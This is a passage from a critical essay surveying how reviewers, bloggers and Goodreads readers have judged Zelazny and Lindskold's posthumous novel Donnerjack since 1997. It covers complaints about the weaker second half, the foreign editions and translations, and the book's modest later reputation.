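The Church of Elish fits this well, with its crowds of converts hoping to see the gods and its members who worry about what the gods will do when they arrive. It fits less well on where the holiness comes from, because Geraci's machines are human inventions that people have raised to divine status, whereas Skyga, Earthma and Seaga insist that they were divine before they became programs.

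Death is a better example of Otto's mixture than any of the three gods, at least early in the book, before he mellows. Donnerjack goes to him because nobody else can give Ayradyss back, and then spends the rest of his life trying to keep Death away from their son.

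## How critics and readers have judged the book since 1997

The first verdicts came in 1997 from two American trade magazines that review new books for shops and libraries. Kirkus Reviews found the novel "prodigiously overcomplicated and overstuffed" and asked why editors are so reluctant to edit, but enjoyed its ingenuity and mischief. Publishers Weekly thought it broke little new ground, though its reviewer liked the ambitious plot and the language and was glad to see Zelazny go out on a high note. (The magazine's website dates this review to December 1981, which must be wrong, since it mentions his death in 1995.)

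Reviews in the specialist magazines followed. Locus' *Table of Contents, August 1997* (1997) lists *Donnerjack* in Carolyn Cushman's column of short reviews, alongside Philip Pullman's *The Subtle Knife* and several other fantasies. Publishers Weekly also called it a fantasy novel, so not all of its first reviewers saw it mainly as a book about computers. William Sanders, the novelist who defended Lindskold's part in the book, reviewed it for *The New York Review of Science Fiction* in April 1998, and Mark L. Olson reviewed it for *Aboriginal Science Fiction* that spring. Olson evidently liked it, because he began his review of *Lord Demon* for the New England Science Fiction Association with "again we have a fun, thoroughly enjoyable book" from the same two writers. Neil Walsh gave *Donnerjack* a good review at SF Site.

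The University of Illinois Press page for *Roger Zelazny*, a 2021 study by F. Brett Cox, acknowledges that many critics believed Zelazny's later novels fell short of his early ones. Much of the disagreement about *Donnerjack* depends on whether reviewers compare it with his famous books of the 1960s or with the weaker ones that came after.

Meyers, who wrote from a review copy, compared *Donnerjack* with *Lord of Light*. He had lost interest in Zelazny in the 1980s and hoped for a last book as good as that one. He thought *Donnerjack* was well worth reading and made readers think about metaphysics and consciousness, but he found it shallow for such a complicated book, and its world "as dull as a suburban mall". He preferred *Lord of Light* because its story of a rebellion still worked as a metaphor for what was happening in the real world.

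The blogger at Visions of Paradise considered Zelazny incomparable until about 1969 and very good until 1978, but thought he wrote mostly throwaways after that. He avoided *Donnerjack* for years because he had bad memories of Zelazny's comic novels with Robert Sheckley, but eventually found a used copy. In 2009 he called it a novel of serious intent and the most interesting Zelazny book he had read since *Bridge of Ashes* (1976). He credited Zelazny with the wonder and Lindskold with the storytelling, though he admitted he might be wrong about her share.

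### The best and worst reviews

SF Reviews, a website that describes its own reviews as "biased and superficial", covered *Donnerjack* in 2001 and shows no points out of five for it. This may only mean that the reviewer didn't rate the book, though some people have taken it to mean "awful". The site uses "Awful" for one point, the rating it gave *Lord Demon*.

In 2012 Todd Martin called *Donnerjack* "a glorious, convoluted turd pile of epic proportions". He put the number of characters at about 300, all of them absurd. Among the things that annoyed him were a mammoth with an anger problem, talking bracelets and a train with a baboon's face that shoots fireworks out of its rear. Chris DeVito wrote in a 2011 comment at Where There Had Been Darkness that he had tried to read the novel at least a dozen times. On his last attempt he gave up after 80 or 90 pages and skimmed the rest. Neither of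 the book's worlds seemed real to him, and he compared reading it to watching old episodes of *Doctor Who* in which the actors stand in front of a dark background because there is no set.

At the other extreme, Robert M. Tilendis, reviewing the book for Rambles in 2004, called it "without doubt Zelazny's finest". He admired the way small revelations gradually connect its many separate stories, and thought the language was tight and the satire sharp. He said dialogue had long been one of Zelazny's weaknesses, but found it fluent and realistic here. Tilendis gave Zelazny the credit for this and said that Lindskold's contribution was invisible. But if the dialogue is better than in the books Zelazny wrote alone, the obvious explanation is that Lindskold wrote some of it.

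Martin and Tilendis describe much the same mixture but disagree about whether it amounts to anything. Tilendis also gives a list, which includes Orpheus, Faust, Rumpelstiltskin, the Argonauts, Ragnarok and the Dirty Dozen, and he enjoyed meeting them all in one book.

People were having this argument about Zelazny long before he worked with Lindskold. *Alvaro Zinos-Amaro Reviews Roger Zelazny by F. Brett Cox* describes the reception of "The Furies", a 1965 story that the writer Theodore Sturgeon called a tour de force and the editor Frederik Pohl rejected as hard to follow and possibly not worth the trouble. Cox considers this typical of a long debate about whether Zelazny was in control of his material. Condensing three planned books into one must have made *Donnerjack* more confusing, but Zelazny's own writing is probably responsible for some of the confusion that readers complain of.

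### Does it get worse as it goes on?

The most common complaint is that the second half is weaker than the first. The Goodreads reader astaliegurec wrote in 2003 that the book starts with plenty of depth but turns shallow about halfway through, and wished people would stop publishing dead writers' unfinished work. Timmy (2009) thought that in the last 50 pages the characters mainly summarise the plot to one another. Daryl would have given the first half five stars, but found the last 50 to 100 pages a big let-down.

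Death is the usual example. In the 2011 discussion at Where There Had Been Darkness, one commenter complained that Death starts out magnificent and ends up smiling far too often. Another remembered him as terrifying at first, and as cool as Kalifriki, the assassin in two of Zelazny's late stories, but losing much of this as the novel went on. The blogger, who had praised Death in his review, reconsidered and agreed, because Death begins with solemn remarks about patience but "cracks a poop joke near the end".

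The plot partly justifies Death's softening, though not the joke. He is hunting a child early in the book and is the hero's ally by the end, and the alliance would be hard to believe if he stayed equally frightening throughout.

Readers who dislike the later chapters often blame Lindskold's prose. Alazzar (2013) objected that she keeps pausing for a laugh. But a fair number of readers struggled most with the beginning, which contains most of Zelazny's own material. Karen Hannum (2018) nearly abandoned the book because its first 70 pages read like background notes on the characters, but she thought the rest was tight. Chris Branch (2024) found the opening disjointed, and DeVito never got past it. These reactions don't fit the idea that the book simply gets worse as Zelazny's share of it shrinks.

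The two halves of the book have different faults. The first has to introduce five or six sets of characters before the reader knows why any of them matter, and the second has to bring them all together and narrate a war. Both problems come from the size of the story, and a better imitation of Zelazny's style wouldn't have solved either.

Several readers would have cut the chapters about Sayjak and his violent tribe of ape-men. Branch says they have no effect on the main plot, and Bonnie Jean (2020) started skimming whenever Sayjak appeared. The chapters may be there because of the Tarzan legend, since a commenter at Where There Had Been Darkness noticed that one of the genii loci is called Nazrat, which is Tarzan backwards.

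The blogger there would instead have removed Alice Hazzard. He thought she came as close as possible to destroying the book, mainly because she is supposed to be a brilliant journalist and the samples of her writing are terrible. He did find her conversations with her mother believable. He added that Zelazny was never great at writing women, and he wondered whether Lindskold was responsible for those scenes.

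Cat Eldridge, reviewing the novel for Green Man Review, rejected these criticisms. He thought it as good as anything Zelazny wrote alone, and said that most of the hostile reviews were tirades against Lindskold for daring to finish it. He has a point about some of them, but the complaints about length and confusion would be just as valid if someone else had written the book. Eldridge also said he had never read anything else by Lindskold, so he was poorly placed to judge how much of the style was hers.

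### A goodbye, or a blender

DeVito's most interesting objection was that much of the novel seemed to consist of bits of other Zelazny books put through a blender. The blogger at Where There Had Been Darkness accepted a lot of this. He had noticed that Death's speech about being necessary to the universe resembles the description of the Steel General, a warrior in *Creatures of Light and Darkness*. He admitted that he was probably being sentimental and had graded the book too high. But to him the borrowings felt like a goodbye, and he smiled whenever he recognised one. DeVito replied that this wasn't how he wanted to remember Zelazny.

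Other admirers were also reminded of earlier Zelazny novels, Visions of Paradise of *To Die in Italbar* (1973) and Eldridge of *Isle of the Dead* (1969), both about a man who has learned to create worlds. Readers who know neither book will miss the resemblance, but the changes of style may also bother them less. The reviewer at The Science Fiction Review, who hadn't opened a Zelazny book for three or four years, noticed that the first and second parts could almost be separate novels, but still called *Donnerjack* one of his favourite reads of the past few years. He normally read only in his lunch breaks, but took this one home for the weekend to finish it.

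Ordinary readers have mostly liked the novel. Of the 1,250 people who had rated it on Goodreads, 65% gave it four or five stars and only 24 gave it one, for an average of about 3.8. That average is probably a little high, since few people pick up a 500-page posthumous novel unless they already like the author. Most of the praise is for the book's inventiveness. David Kopaska-Merkel thought it kept all the magic of Zelazny at his best, and Dan called it science fiction at its best despite finding its characters "super shallow".

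### Editions and translations

Author Wars, an online bibliography, lists the Avon hardback at $24, a book club edition at half that price, a collector's edition from the Easton Press and a mass-market paperback that later appeared under the HarperCollins name. These publishers are all American, but Lindskold says the novel was also sold to Russian, Croatian, Hebrew, Bulgarian and Polish publishers, a respectable number for a long book with a mixed reception. She gives no sales figures.

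The Russian edition came out in Moscow in 1999, according to *Доннерджек*, a catalogue entry from the Scientific Library of Tomsk State University. Maryna, who reviewed the novel in Russian in 2013, took almost eleven hours to read it, though a book of that length usually takes her four at most. She compared her impressions to a sine wave, going from delight to horror and back. She liked the mixture of myth and virtual reality but thought there was far too much of everything, much as Kirkus had. Some of the horror came from the translation, which had so many mistakes that she hoped she had downloaded an amateur one. The Bulgarian edition translates the gods' names, so Skyga and Seaga appear in Blazhev's review as Nebebog and Morebog, roughly "Skygod" and "Seagod".

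### Its reputation now

In July 2000 the columnist Bob Lewis mentioned *Donnerjack* in the computer magazine *InfoWorld*, in a column asking whether the internet was really as great an invention as the wheel and the printing press. People have since cited the column for the idea that the novel foresaw the internet. It can't have, because the internet was in use before Zelazny started writing the book, and by 1997 many of its first readers were online. Meyers remarked in his review that Gibson's cyberspace was already beginning to appear on the internet.

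There is a better case that Zelazny and Lindskold anticipated online worlds where people live and don't just look things up. The Science Fiction Review compares Virtú to an infinitely more complex version of the 2004 online game *World of Warcraft*, and a Goodreads reader in 2018 thought it was what the 2003 virtual world *Second Life* should have been. Drew Boswell (2020) says the novel almost anticipates *The Matrix*, released two years after it. None of the reviewers offers evidence that the makers of the games or the film had read the book, and Gibson and Stephenson had described shared virtual worlds before it appeared.

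Critics who survey Zelazny's whole career pay *Donnerjack* little attention. SF Encyclopedia lists it among his works, but the essay on him, last updated in June 2025, doesn't discuss it. The essay describes his last books, mostly collaborations, as "amply competent", and calls the computer game *Chronomaster* his final achievement. That is a strange choice if Tilendis was right to praise *Donnerjack* so highly, though Zelazny did finish the game before he died and left the novel incomplete.

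Cox's study is the most thorough recent assessment. Its last full chapter stops in 1995, and Rockwood, in *Review of Roger Zelazny*, says an afterword summarises the posthumous books. According to Zinos-Amaro, Cox names three major achievements from Zelazny's last fifteen years: the novels *Eye of Cat* (1982) and *A Night in the Lonesome October* (1993), and the novella "24 Views of Mt. Fuji, by Hokusai" (1985). *Donnerjack* was at a disadvantage because Cox was choosing from work published in Zelazny's lifetime. George R. R. Martin's opinion may count for more. He knew how excited Zelazny was about *Donnerjack*, yet Rockwood reports that he considered *A Night in the Lonesome October* the "last great novel". He may have meant only the last one Zelazny completed.

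The novella on Cox's list shares *Donnerjack*'s subject, with computer networks and a human mind projected into virtual landscapes. Rockwood notes that it came out only a year after Gibson's *Neuromancer*. It won a Hugo award, and even the blogger at Visions of Paradise, who disliked nearly everything Zelazny wrote after 1978, made an exception for it. A critic who wants to show what Zelazny thought about minds in machines can use the novella instead of *Donnerjack*, since it is much shorter and Zelazny finished it himself.

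Some of the neglect has little to do with *Donnerjack*. Cox regrets that scholars have never studied Zelazny as closely as his contemporaries Ursula K. Le Guin, Joanna Russ and Samuel R. Delany. Zinos-Amaro suggests one reason is that the other three lived much longer and could take part in discussions of their own work. There is no sign that *Donnerjack* has influenced the debate about AI. The only book suggested as its literary descendant is Ernest Cline's *Ready Player One* (2011), which is set largely in a virtual world. Branch noted that the two books share some elements and that any influence would have to run from *Donnerjack* to Cline, but he didn't claim that Cline had read it.
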